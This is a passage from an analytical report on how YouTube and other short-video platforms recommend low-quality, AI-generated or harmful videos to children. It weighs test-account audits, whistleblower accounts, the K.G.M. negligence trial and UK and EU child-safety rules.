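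Losing payment does not remove a video or necessarily stop YouTube from recommending it. It reduces the incentive to make such videos, so it should deter businesses that depend on advertising more than people who upload for other reasons. The effect may also be slow, since existing videos cost nothing to leave online. Engadget's *YouTube is cutting off AI music from subscription revenue* reports that YouTube has also announced it will stop paying subscription revenue for fully AI-generated music. That rule depends on how a song was made, whereas the July rules allow AI videos that show originality.

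### What mistakes cost human creators

Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports complaints from "faceless" creators, including animators, puppeteers and narrators who do not appear in their videos. They say YouTube's algorithm now favours hosts on camera and penalises work made entirely by people. Fandom Pulse's *YouTube’s AI Demonetization Wave Is Hitting Legitimate Creators* describes three channels that it says used no AI, but which YouTube stopped paying for "inauthentic" content. Fandom Pulse is a partisan blog, and the creators have an interest in the outcome, so these accounts show that creators are complaining, but not how common the errors are.

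The best figure on errors comes from Google. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* describes a company paper about software that finds groups of related spam channels. YouTube closed 130,000 channels in six months and reversed less than 1% of its decisions. If that is a share of all closures, YouTube reversed fewer than 1,300. This figure can understate mistakes, because a closure is reversed only if the creator appeals and wins. If only one in five wrongly closed channels managed this, there could be as many as 6,500 mistakes, or 5% of closures. To measure the error rate properly, YouTube would have to review a random sample of closures, including those nobody contested.

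Appeals are harder for faceless creators than for others. IBTimes Australia's *YouTube Cracks Down on Mass-Produced AI Content* reports that YouTube advises creators to support an appeal with a short video showing human involvement in their work. An animator can film a drawing in progress, but a creator who stays off camera for safety or privacy may have to give up some of that privacy to be paid.

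Visible hosts are also easy to hire, and The Next Web reports that producers of AI videos have used actors as presenters to avoid detection. A large operation can spread an actor's fee over hundreds of videos, while a person who makes one careful cartoon a month cannot. If YouTube treats a visible host as a sign of authenticity, it may drive out independent animators while keeping mass producers. Children would lose out too, because much of the best work for small children consists of drawings, puppets and songs.

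It makes sense for YouTube to exclude videos from children's recommendations on fairly weak evidence of harm, but to require much stronger evidence, checked by a person, before it stops payment or closes a channel. If YouTube wrongly leaves a gentle cartoon out of a child's recommendations, the child can watch another one and the creator loses some views. If it wrongly closes the channel, the creator may lose a livelihood. Missing a disturbing cartoon harms the child directly. Even leaving a video out of recommendations needs an explanation and a way to appeal, since Laud lost most of his audience although YouTube had found no fault with his channel.

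## Tests from outside: what children's accounts are recommended

YouTube has published a figure for the growth of high-quality viewing on YouTube Kids, but not for how often it recommends harmful videos to children. People outside the company cannot see its records, so some test it by imitating a child. In a test-account audit, researchers set up accounts that pose as particular users and record what the platform recommends. Audits and similar tests have found disturbing cartoons, nonsensical AI videos, extreme diets and sexualised footage of minors. These tests are much less informative about how many real children see such videos.

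### How a test-account audit works

The researchers enter an age and a gender for the imaginary child. They can also make the account appear to be in another country by using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through that country. They then use the account according to a script, which might involve watching a few starting videos, following some channels or only scrolling. They save the recommendations, and people or a classifier decide which ones are harmful.

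Audits are best at showing that something can happen. If a platform says it keeps a certain kind of video away from 13-year-olds, a few such recommendations to a test account are enough to show that the safeguard has gaps. Audits can also identify causes. If researchers use many pairs of accounts in the same way and vary only the stated age, a consistent difference in recommendations must come from the age. Repeating an audit a year later can show whether recommendations have changed, provided the script and the definition of harm stay the same.

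A result such as "10% of recommendations were harmful" is harder to interpret, because it describes accounts that behaved in one particular way and can depend on how the judges define harm.

### Random browsing from toddlers' videos

After the Elsagate scandal, Papadamou and colleagues carried out an early large study, *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (2019). They trained a classifier to recognise inappropriate videos aimed at toddlers, with 84.3% accuracy, and used it to study what happens when a child starts from a harmless video and browses at random. They concluded that small children were likely to come across disturbing videos.

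A child's chance of seeing an inappropriate video depends on how many recommendations they follow. Papadamou's later thesis, *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021), found that 1.1% of 233,337 Elsagate-related videos and 0.5% of 154,957 other children's videos were inappropriate for toddlers. If each recommendation had an independent 1.1% chance of being inappropriate, a child who followed 10 would see at least one inappropriate video about 10% of the time, and a child who followed 100 would do so about 67% of the time. Real recommendations are not independent, because each one depends on the video before it, which is a reason to simulate the browsing instead of relying on the overall share.

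These percentages are sensitive to the classifier's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless video in 200, those errors alone could account for the 0.5%. The label was also broad. According to *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022), a follow-up study, "disturbing" covered any video aimed at children, and not age-restricted, that contained sexual hints, horror scenes, inappropriate language, graphic nudity or child abuse. A swear word and an act of abuse counted equally. The follow-up also found that in mid-2021 about 95% of the accounts with reported disturbing videos still had public videos.

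### AI videos recommended after nursery rhymes

The New York Times examined newer material in February 2026. In *How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed*, Lajka reports that the newspaper watched videos from popular children's channels, such as CoComelon, Bluey and Ms. Rachel, over several weeks and at different times of day. It then scrolled in 15-minute sessions through the Shorts that YouTube recommended. It reviewed more than 1,000 videos in total.

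The newspaper used a private browser instead of an account with a stated age, so YouTube could base its recommendations on little except the videos just watched. The test resembles a toddler using a new tablet more than one using a parent's account, which usually has a long viewing history.

In one 15-minute session that followed CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. This figure is for that session alone, not an average over the 1,000 videos. If the session included 40 videos, for example, the share in similar sessions could easily be anywhere from about 25% to 55%. Still, it shows that a child who starts with one of the best-known nursery-rhyme channels can be shown many videos that appear to contain AI-generated visuals within 15 minutes.

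Reporters checked each video by hand for visual errors or YouTube's "altered or synthetic content" label, and also used AI-detection software. The article gives no error rate for either method. Some of the AI videos were smooth enough to escape casual notice, so the reporters may have missed others.

Many of the videos had obvious defects. In one version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a horse with two arms and four legs hatched from an egg. In another video, animals formed from paint squirted into a glass of water and grew mermaid tails. Some people and animals had warped faces or extra body parts, and the on-screen text was often garbled. Most of the videos had no coherent story, and none lasted longer than about 30 seconds. Many of the channels still described themselves as educational for toddlers or preschoolers.

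Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, called the videos "just attention capture" and feared that the most fantastical ones could overload a child's thinking. Rachel Barr, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown University, criticised a popular genre in which AI animals dive into swimming pools. The animal and the pool may look real even though the dive does not, so a small child has to work out which parts to believe. Barr also said that short videos move too fast for children under 5 and rarely include enough context. She acknowledged that few studies have examined how such videos affect young children, so these concerns rest on expert judgement.

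Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan who now makes AI videos for children full-time, defended the format, saying that television and other YouTube channels for children also rely heavily on visual effects. The comparison is fair as far as effects go, but a 30-second clip has no room for most of what the producers of *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood*, whom Lajka also interviewed, do. They plan each episode around two stories and a repeated song, work with child development experts and leave long pauses for children to respond.

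The newspaper sent YouTube five channels as examples. YouTube suspended all five from its revenue-sharing programme and blocked them from YouTube Kids. It also removed three realistic AI videos from the Kids app. It took one other video off the site for breaking its child safety rules. That video showed animals being chased and changing colour when somebody injected them with a syringe. Similar videos stayed up on the same channel.

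YouTube's response suggests its rules already covered these channels and it had failed to apply them. By then it had published its quality principles for children's videos and made tackling low-quality AI videos a priority for the year. Five channels chosen by journalists cannot show how often YouTube's systems miss such material, but the similar videos left on the channel suggest YouTube dealt with the examples one at a time.

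### Made with AI, low quality and harmful

The New York Times' 40% figure is only the share of videos that appeared to use AI. Using AI doesn't necessarily make a video low quality, and even a low-quality video may be harmless.

The video of a horse hatching from an egg is AI-made and low quality, since it teaches nothing accurate about horses or eggs. It is less clear whether it harms anyone. One such clip is probably no worse for a child than a dull cartoon, but hours of them every week might crowd out better viewing or confuse a child who is still learning what animals do. The syringe video is AI-made and harmful by YouTube's own rules. The imitation Peppa Pig cartoon that James Bridle found in 2017, long before AI video tools were common, was frightening but might have passed a test of production quality. An AI-made video with a clear, gentle story might be neither low quality nor harmful.

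The American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents to avoid AI-generated and highly sensationalised videos for young children. Avoiding AI-generated videos is sensible for a parent who has seconds to decide, because such videos currently tend to have many faults. However, whether a video is AI-generated would be a weak ranking signal. As AI tools improve, extra limbs and garbled text will become rarer, but fixing these visual faults will not improve a video's story.

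AI labels are of limited help to parents. YouTube requires creators to disclose the use of AI in realistic videos, but the newspaper found that they do so inconsistently. YouTube does not require the label on animated videos for children.

### Eating-disorder videos: from one in three to one in nine

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, has tested YouTube with accounts posing as 13-year-old girls. It reported that harmful eating-disorder videos made up about one in three recommendations in 2024 and one in nine in 2026. Whether these figures show a real improvement depends partly on how the group ran each test.

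For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024), researchers searched YouTube for 20 phrases such as "ED inspo" ("ED" stands for eating disorder). From the top results, they picked 100 videos or playlists they judged harmful. They opened each one from the girl's account and recorded the first ten videos in the "Up Next" panel beside it. They cleared the account's history each time, so every test imitated a girl watching such a video for the first time. A second report by the Center (2025) used the same approach on a smaller scale with an account that appeared to be in Ireland.

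| | United States, July–August 2024 | Ireland, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting videos | 100 | 10 |
| Recommendations checked | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmful eating-disorder videos | 34.4% | 33% |
| All videos about eating disorders or weight loss | 63.8% | 72% |
| Reported videos that stayed up with no age restriction or warning | 81 of 100 | 22 of 28 |

The harmful recommendations included images of skeletal bodies offered as inspiration and diaries of the "Anorexia Boot Camp" diet, which allows at most 500 calories a day. In the American test, 5% of recommendations also involved self-harm or suicide. YouTube acted on even fewer of the Irish reports than the table suggests. Six of the reported videos were no longer freely available after two weeks, but creators had made three of them private. YouTube had removed two and age-restricted one.

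The group's researchers judged harm by asking whether a video broke YouTube's own policies, which forbid content that promotes eating disorders or shows behaviour that viewers could imitate. This is a good standard because YouTube cannot dismiss the rules as someone else's. The researchers still had to interpret the policies. For example, they counted a "what I eat in a day" video as a violation if it mentioned disordered eating or showed fewer than 1,200 calories. In the American test, at least two researchers agreed on each label, and in the Irish test, two researchers settled disagreements by discussion. This makes the labels more consistent, but the reports do not give the rate of agreement before discussion.

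The starting videos matter even more, because each test began after the girl had found and opened a harmful video. "One in three" therefore describes what YouTube recommends to somebody who has already shown an interest, not to an ordinary 13-year-old. Those recommendations are still important, because girls who search for these phrases are likely to be at greater risk than others.

MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026) reports that the group used accounts of 13-year-old girls in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union for the repeat test. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's campaign page, *What I Wish I’d Never Seen*, also says the one-in-nine figure refers to harmful eating-disorder videos recommended to young girls. The age, sex and category of harm therefore match those in the 2024 tests.

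The two tests may have used different kinds of starting videos. 444, a Hungarian news site relaying a BBC report, describes the test as a repeat of the 2024 one but says the accounts watched videos about dieting and body image. This could be a loose description of the same kind of harmful video, but if some were milder, they could have lowered the result without any change at YouTube. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 34% of recommendations are harmful after a harmful starting video and 2% after an ordinary diet video. If 30% of the starting videos were harmful, the test would find that about 12% of recommendations were harmful, close to one in nine.

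A real improvement seems likely. The fall is large, the group presents it as a like-for-like comparison, and a campaign against YouTube has little reason to exaggerate YouTube's progress. Tubefilter's *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there's more work to do* (2026) notes that YouTube was already acting against rule-breaking eating-disorder videos at the time of the first study. The group campaigns for regulation, so it does have a reason to credit it. Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said the changes show that properly enforced rules can protect people, but the test does not establish that. Comparing the American accounts with the European and British ones would provide some evidence, although YouTube could have made the same changes everywhere in response to laws in only some places.

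The remaining risk is also larger than a fall of two-thirds might suggest. If harmful videos were spread evenly, the chance of finding at least one in a panel of ten recommendations would have fallen from about 99% to about 69%. They probably cluster beside certain videos, though, which would make the 69% figure lower.

The 2024 method could also miss some of YouTube's safeguards. YouTube limits how often it repeats recommendations about body ideals to teenagers, but a limit on repetition can hardly work on an account whose history researchers keep erasing. The 2024 tests also left out Shorts, because the panel does not appear beside them.

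### Harmful teen videos on Douyin and Kwai

The largest recent audit covers two Chinese short-video apps. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) based their test accounts on a survey of 683 Chinese adolescents. Some accounts started with no history. Others first liked 10 to 20 ordinary videos, such as ones about campus life, and followed 30 to 50 typical creators. After that, the accounts only collected the apps' recommendations.

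In July, October and December 2025, the accounts received 168,165 videos, of which a classifier marked 10,268, or 6.11%, as potentially harmful to teenagers. Just over half of these showed minors in sexualised ways, such as performing suggestive dances, often with innocent captions. Another 16.8% showed dangerous stunts, and 10.4% promoted unhealthy habits such as smoking.

People judged harm only in the videos used to build and test the classifier. Three trained annotators sorted harmful videos into categories based on China's rules for protecting minors online, and met weekly to keep their standards consistent. Agreement between each pair of annotators was very high, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the annotators applied the categories consistently, but it doesn't show that the categories capture what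 harms teenagers.

The classifier is a weaker point. In its main test it caught 92% of harmful videos and wrongly flagged 3.43% of harmless ones. Half of the test videos were harmful, but most videos in a real feed are harmless, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged videos there. If the test's error rates held in the feeds, the reported 6.11% would correspond to a true share of harmful videos of about 3%, and more than half of the flagged videos would be harmless. But the 3.43% corresponds to about six mistakes among some 175 harmless videos, so the error rate in the feeds could be quite different. The researchers could settle this by having people check a random sample of the flagged videos.

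Zhou and colleagues also compared likes on 500 harmful and 500 harmless videos from each app. Harmful videos averaged half as many likes as harmless ones on Douyin and 89% as many on Kwai. Any harmless videos that the classifier flagged by mistake would tend to narrow these gaps, so the real differences may be larger.

This counts against the idea that harmful videos spread because everyone likes them, but it does not show that a ranking based on likes would rank them lower. The comparison uses total likes, which depend on how many people saw a video, whereas a recommender predicts how likely a viewer is to like it. A harmful video with 2,500 likes from 25,000 views has half as many likes as a harmless one with 5,000 likes from 100,000 views, but its like rate is twice as high, at 10% rather than 5%.

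On the sexualised videos, 43% of comments were positive. Many were remarks such as "so cute!", which Zhou and colleagues think are probably grooming, meaning attempts by adults to win a child's trust in order to abuse them. A system that counted such comments as satisfaction would treat possible grooming as a reason to recommend the video. On videos of self-injury, 3.5% of comments expressed a wish to copy it.

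Both apps have a Youth Mode, which blocked every harmful video in the tests. However, only 30% to 41% of adolescents in the survey used it, mainly because the others found it unnecessary or too restrictive.

### 4,492 short videos from three platforms

*Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (Xue, Nishimine and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,492 short videos that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube recommended to 396 test profiles in April and May 2023. The profiles represented 8-year-olds, 16-year-olds, and 16-year-olds with mental health difficulties, divided equally between boys and girls and between Black and white children.

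A team of 32 people judged whether each video was "problematic" (unsuitable for children under 13, for example because of nudity or violence) or "mentally distressing". The second category included anything that might make viewers feel there was something wrong with them. Examples ranged from true crime and frightening animals to make-up tutorials and luxury lifestyles, so the category is far broader than most parents' idea of a harmful video.

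A video counted as problematic or distressing if at least one judge marked it. This rule catches subtle harm that most people overlook, but it also lets mistakes accumulate. If ten judges each wrongly marked 2% of harmless videos, and their mistakes were unrelated, about 18% of harmless videos would be counted this way.

The published averages show roughly how far the judges agreed. Across all videos, an average of 17% of the judges marked a video as distressing. Among the videos with usable English captions, about half counted as distressing. If those videos were typical, only about a third of the judges marked the average "distressing" video, and the same calculation gives about 40% for problematic videos. Xue and colleagues' finding that 36% of the videos aimed at children were distressing, problematic or both therefore includes many videos that most of the judges would have passed.

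Distressing videos had fewer views and likes than others, while problematic videos did not differ significantly. As with the Chinese apps, these counts are totals, so they may partly reflect how widely the platforms had shown each video.

Unsafe videos in the study tended to be darker and less colourful, and Xue and colleagues propose using such features to help detect them. But videos aimed at children tended to be bright and colourful, as many of the Elsagate cartoons were, so a classifier that relied too much on darkness might find crime clips and miss a cheerful-looking cartoon with a cruel plot. Among children's videos, a faster tempo was a common sign of both kinds of unsafe video.

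### From test accounts to real children

An audit's results can change dramatically with the script its test accounts follow. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, since renamed the Center for Countering Digital Harm, tested TikTok with accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. *Protect Kids from Online Harm* reports that suicide and self-harm recommendations became 19 times as common after researchers simulated worsening anxiety about the boys' bodies. TikTok evidently responds strongly to such behaviour, which is alarming, but it also means that researchers can raise or lower the amount of harm they find by choosing how anxious the simulated boys are.

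Scripts can also understate harm. A real child may use an app for years, while a test account lasts for days or even a single page. Platforms may recognise crude test accounts and treat them differently, which is one reason Zhou and colleagues modelled theirs on real teenagers. Many children also watch under an adult's name, without the protections that an audit tests when it enters a child's true age. One mother told the New York Times that her 2-year-old had learned to scroll through Shorts on the mother's own account.

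To estimate how many real children see harmful videos, researchers would need to know how many of them behave like the test account. Suppose one 13-year-old girl in 200 opens a harmful eating-disorder video in a given month and then looks at 20 recommendations. If one in nine of those is harmful, she sees about two more harmful videos. The average across all 200 girls is about 0.01, which would look negligible in a company's statistics even though one girl, who may already be ill, sees all of these videos. Both figures are needed, but audits supply only the rate for girls who have already opened a harmful video.

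Audits also reveal little about why a video was recommended. YouTube might recommend an extreme diet to a girl because similar viewers watched it, because the system predicted a long watch time or a high survey rating, or because a harm classifier missed the video. An auditor would see the same recommendation in each case. Researchers can vary the account's behaviour, as Zhou and colleagues did when they found that viewing the comments on harmful videos led to 50% more harmful recommendations within 24 hours. This identifies a behaviour that affects recommendations, but not which prediction or weight produces the effect. These studies therefore can't show whether a quality rating helped a harmful video reach a child, which only the platform could find out, by running an A/B test.

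## Internal documents, court cases and law: child safety against growth

Researchers can use test accounts to record what a platform recommended, but not to find out what its staff knew or which remedies they rejected. Evidence of that comes from companies' replies to journalists, employees who speak out and documents disclosed through lawsuits. Most of it reaches the public through someone arguing for a position, so it matters who selected it.

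### Home videos of children

In June 2019 the New York Times reported that YouTube was recommending ordinary family videos of children to people who had been watching sexual material. In the version the NZ Herald carried, a mother from a suburb of Rio de Janeiro describes a clip her 10-year-old daughter posted of herself and a friend swimming at home. The clip had 400,000 views within days.

Researchers Jonas Kaiser, Yasodara Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch came across the pattern while studying YouTube in Brazil. Their server opened a video, followed YouTube's top recommendations, and repeated this thousands of times. When it started from sexually themed videos, the recommendations often moved towards younger women, then to women posing in children's clothes, and then abruptly to a near-endless stream of videos of partially clothed children, including girls of five or six.

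The harm from the pool video came from who received it and what YouTube placed around it, and a rater who scores one video at a time sees neither. Any revealing frames in such videos were brief and looked accidental, so a rater would have correctly found nothing wrong with the video itself. It would also have received the same score whether YouTube was about to recommend it to the girl's cousins or to a stranger who had just watched 20 others like it.

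As with flat-earth videos, better predictions of satisfaction would have made the problem worse, by matching the videos more accurately to viewers with a sexual interest in children. Kaiser called the recommendations "disturbingly on point". The children at risk were the ones on screen, so even a perfect survey of viewers would not have measured the harm to them.

The researchers said that ending all recommendations of videos of children would prevent a repeat. YouTube could already identify such videos automatically, but it refused because recommendations are the largest source of traffic and removing them would hurt creators who depend on those clicks. MIT Technology Review (2019) also reported the refusal. YouTube did promise to limit recommendations of videos it judged to put children at risk.

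Concern for creators is a reasonable objection to a complete ban, which would have affected science programmes with child presenters as much as swimming-pool videos, but it is a weaker objection to a narrower rule. The girl in Brazil was not earning a living from her channel, so YouTube could have stopped recommending home videos from accounts like hers and kept recommending professional ones. If YouTube applies the limit it promised instead by judging each video separately, the limit has the same weakness as a rater's score. YouTube had been excluding videos of minors in risky situations since 2016, but the pool video still reached its audience.

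Jennifer O'Connor, YouTube's product director for trust and safety, disputed part of the finding, saying it was not clear that recommendations led viewers in any one direction. When the newspaper alerted YouTube, the site's recommendations immediately stopped linking some of the videos to one another. The company attributed this to routine adjustments. *On YouTube's Digital Playground* (2019), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where the three worked, says the discovery led to a change of policy. The view counts are stronger evidence than most audits provide because they came from real viewing, though nobody outside YouTube knows how many of the viewers had a sexual motive.

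### Insiders at Meta and TikTok

In March 2026 the BBC published, and MyJoyOnline republished, accounts from more than a dozen whistleblowers and other insiders. A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim, had worked on reducing borderline posts, such as misogyny and conspiracy theories. He said senior management, worried about competition from TikTok, then told his team to allow more of them and gave Meta's falling share price as the reason.

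Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, said that safety staff had less power than the teams running Instagram Reels, Meta's competitor to TikTok. Safety staff needed those teams' agreement to introduce a protection, and the teams had a reason to refuse because toxic material attracted more engagement. Another former employee said that Meta assigned 700 staff to expanding Reels while it denied safety teams two child-protection specialists. If these accounts are right, the people responsible for growth could veto child-safety measures, even though child safety was formally one of Meta's goals.

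Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024, said that the engineers paid little attention to what posts contained because "all the content is just an ID, a different number." He said they relied on safety teams to remove harmful posts first. If the safety teams missed a harmful post, the engine could recommend it like any other. Ding said that he began to see more borderline posts as TikTok adjusted its algorithm almost every week.

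Meta denied deliberately amplifying harmful content for money, and TikTok called the claims fabricated. Motyl's account is better supported than Tim's. Motyl supplied internal research, which found that bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels than in comments on Instagram's main feed. This supports the claim that Meta knew Reels had a problem, though the finding is about comments, not recommended videos. Tim is anonymous and was repeating what managers had told him about their motives.

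An anonymous member of TikTok's safety staff also showed the BBC a dashboard on which the case of a politician who had been compared to a chicken had a higher priority than that of a 16-year-old in Iraq who reported sexualised images of herself. TikTok replied that separate teams handle child-safety cases in parallel, which cannot be checked from one team's queue.

Employees' messages from the time are better evidence of what a company knew than interviews years later. McQue (2026), in *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms*, drew on court records in which TikTok employees warned that minors were appearing in sexual content that viewers could pay to see, with TikTok taking a share, and that users under 18 were getting around age restrictions. One executive wrote of "fighting about fixing this for months" with colleagues who did not think the harms were severe enough. These warnings concern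 payments and age checks more than ranking, but they describe the same kind of internal dispute.

### The Los Angeles trial

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as Kaley or K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later. She testified that she became depressed and developed body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in her appearance. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

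Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 makes such cases hard to bring because it generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore argued that the products were defective. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* lists the features they blamed: endless scrolling, videos that play automatically, and recommendation systems that keep choosing material intended to hold attention. In November 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the case against Meta go to a jury (Los Angeles County Superior Court, 2025). She ruled that Meta could argue that the content had caused Kaley's injuries, but that Kaley had evidence that features drawing her into compulsive viewing were a substantial factor.

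According to the AEI, a think tank, the jury instructions also barred jurors from holding a company liable for "recommending any third-party content" to Kaley. Jurors could consider only harm from the platforms' design or operation, which included YouTube's autoplay feature but not its choice of which video to play. The jury did not decide whether YouTube had recommended harmful videos, and the verdict contains no finding about raters, satisfaction surveys or quality scores.

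At the trial, Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who wrote YouTube's 2021 account of its recommendation system, had to defend a goal of raising viewing to more than a billion hours a day by 2016. The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reports that Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, also told jurors that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price. Goodrow answered that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" but to give people value. He said YouTube regards endless scrolling as a failure, because it means the system has not found what the viewer wanted.

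Goodrow's answer fits YouTube's current satisfaction surveys better than the period of the billion-hour goal. Kaley turned six in about 2012, the year YouTube switched to watch time. A company can sincerely want to give people value and still set its engineers a target in hours. During those years, YouTube counted more hours as success whether a child was enjoying herself or could not stop watching.

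Lanier also showed jurors documents from Meta. One advised that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that safety had always been a priority and asked why people would keep using a product if they were having a bad experience. His argument relies on return visits as a proxy for a good experience, but the lawsuit was about people who return because they find it hard to stop.

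The companies' main defence was that Kaley's difficulties had other causes. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes medical records indicating emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. Google's lawyer cited Kaley's sworn testimony that she was not addicted to YouTube, according to Fortune (2026). Google also argued that YouTube is a streaming service, not a social media site.

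The jury had to decide only whether the design was a substantial factor in her distress, and found that it was. It awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70% and Google 30%. The Daily Journal reports that jurors split 10–2 on the negligence questions, found that both companies had acted with malice, and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Google's share of the combined damages was $1.8 million.

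### After the verdict

Kuhl denied Google and Meta a new trial on 9 June. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content" (CNA, *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*). She held that Section 230 does not cover a company's design choices.

The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented the plaintiff, quotes the ruling in *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) as finding substantial evidence "suggesting that YouTube prioritized its own profits" over the safety of minors. On such a motion, Judge Kuhl had to decide whether the evidence was enough to support the jury's decision, so the quote does not mean that Kuhl independently reached the same conclusion.

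Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported, and YouTube appealed the same month. The appeals will probably test the distinction between design and content. In Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates*, critics argue that nobody would get hooked on a feed of television static, so the cases must be about content. Content does matter, since autoplay keeps a child watching only if the next video appeals to her. But the same video can be harder to leave when another starts automatically, and the company controls autoplay regardless of what its users upload.

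There has been no second verdict in the Los Angeles series. YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled a case due for trial in August, and the plaintiff dropped the remaining claims against Meta. YouTube and TikTok then settled with the next two plaintiffs. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with one of these plaintiffs days before the October trial and with the other during jury selection. Snap settled on 2 November, which ended the trial before it had properly begun, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Settlements spare companies the risk of a verdict, but they mean less evidence is heard in open court.

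School districts have had less success in state courts. Curley (2026) reports in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* that a California appeals court refused in November to revive four districts' negligence and nuisance claims.

### Exhibits selected by a critic

The internal document that bears most directly on quality comes from parallel litigation in the federal courts. The Tech Oversight Project's *YouTube* (2026), a campaign group's selection of exhibits, quotes an August 2024 draft on the wellbeing of teenagers who use YouTube unsupervised. In it, staff named two main challenges: "low quality content recommendations" that could make unhealthy beliefs or behaviour seem normal, and prolonged, unintended use that displaced sleep and time with friends.

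The draft is good evidence that YouTube's specialists thought its recommendations were still exposing teenagers to such videos three years after the company published quality principles for children's content. It doesn't show that YouTube ignored the specialists. Staff often describe a problem to get permission to fix it, and YouTube introduced quality principles for teenagers in January 2026.

Other exhibits suggest that wellbeing conflicted with growth or was given lower priority than other projects. In a 2019 strategy paper, staff wrote that increasing daily usage was "not well aligned" with efforts to improve digital wellbeing. According to a 2021 exhibit, YouTube had considered helping late-night viewers fall asleep, but the idea offered a lower return on investment than some other projects. The campaign group presents this as YouTube putting profit before children's sleep, but the exhibit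 is a plan for digital wellbeing work, so the projects given priority may also have been safety features. Staff also did not explain in the quoted sentence how they measured the return.

Other parts of the group's presentation also call for caution. A 2018 document estimated that about 32 million people aged 13 to 24 habitually watched for more than two hours a day. The group describes them as minors, though many must have been adults. The document also noted that teenage "night owls" were 88% more likely to have emotional and behavioural problems. The group writes that they were more likely to develop these problems, which implies causation, but teenagers who already have problems may sleep badly and watch more. The group also joins an employee's comment from 2021 to the 2024 wellbeing draft in a single quotation, with only an ellipsis between them.

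The best-known line in the collection, from 2012, is "Goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction." Creator Handbook reports that a YouTube executive accepted the message as authentic but said it referred to a separate app for making videos. The exhibit's title, which mentions a review of an "iOS Creator App", supports that explanation, so the line is poor evidence about how YouTube designed its recommendations.

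The selection of evidence can also favour a company. James Beser, who directs YouTube's products for children and teenagers, testified that his team kept its chat history switched off because junior staff had been reading old messages out of context. Some discussions of children's safety therefore no longer exist for either side to quote. The surviving documents can establish that particular people knew of a problem on a particular date, but not how often the company put safety first, because the lawyers suing it have little reason to present those decisions.

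### From a competing goal to a legal limit

A company that protects children in ways that reduce viewing may lose that viewing to a rival. Tim said Meta feared losing it to TikTok. Meta's August 2026 settlement with American states shows the same concern. Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion and to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026) reports that part of the deal depended on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes, such as limits on daily screen time. Legislation can bind all the competitors at once. It can also stop executives from weakening a protection because it reduces visits, which is why Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" penalty.

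Britain has come close to writing a harm limit into law. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom published codes for protecting children in April 2025, and the duties took effect that July. To follow the codes, a service that has a recommender and a significant risk of pornography, or of content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, must keep anything likely to be such content out of children's recommendations, however high its predicted satisfaction. The service may instead give low prominence to some other categories, including violent videos and dangerous stunts. This is closer to a weight than a limit, so a popular enough video could still appear.

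The Act's definition of violent content includes realistic depictions of serious violence against a "fictional creature". Whether it covers the imitation cartoon in which a dentist tortures Peppa Pig would depend on whether a regulator judged the violence realistic and serious enough. Videos that are merely incoherent or hard to stop watching do not fit these categories. The codes also depend on a service identifying which users are children and on its classifiers detecting the videos. These rules would not have protected the girl in the pool video either, because they govern what children are shown, and the danger to her came from adults.

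The European Union's rules are broader but less specific. Article 28 of its Digital Services Act requires platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on how to do this. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies with Article 28. They advise platforms to rely more on what children explicitly say they want than on what their behaviour implies, to keep children from repeatedly seeing material that is risky in large amounts, and to let children reset their recommendations. They also recommend making minors' accounts private by default, which would keep strangers from seeing many of the videos children upload.

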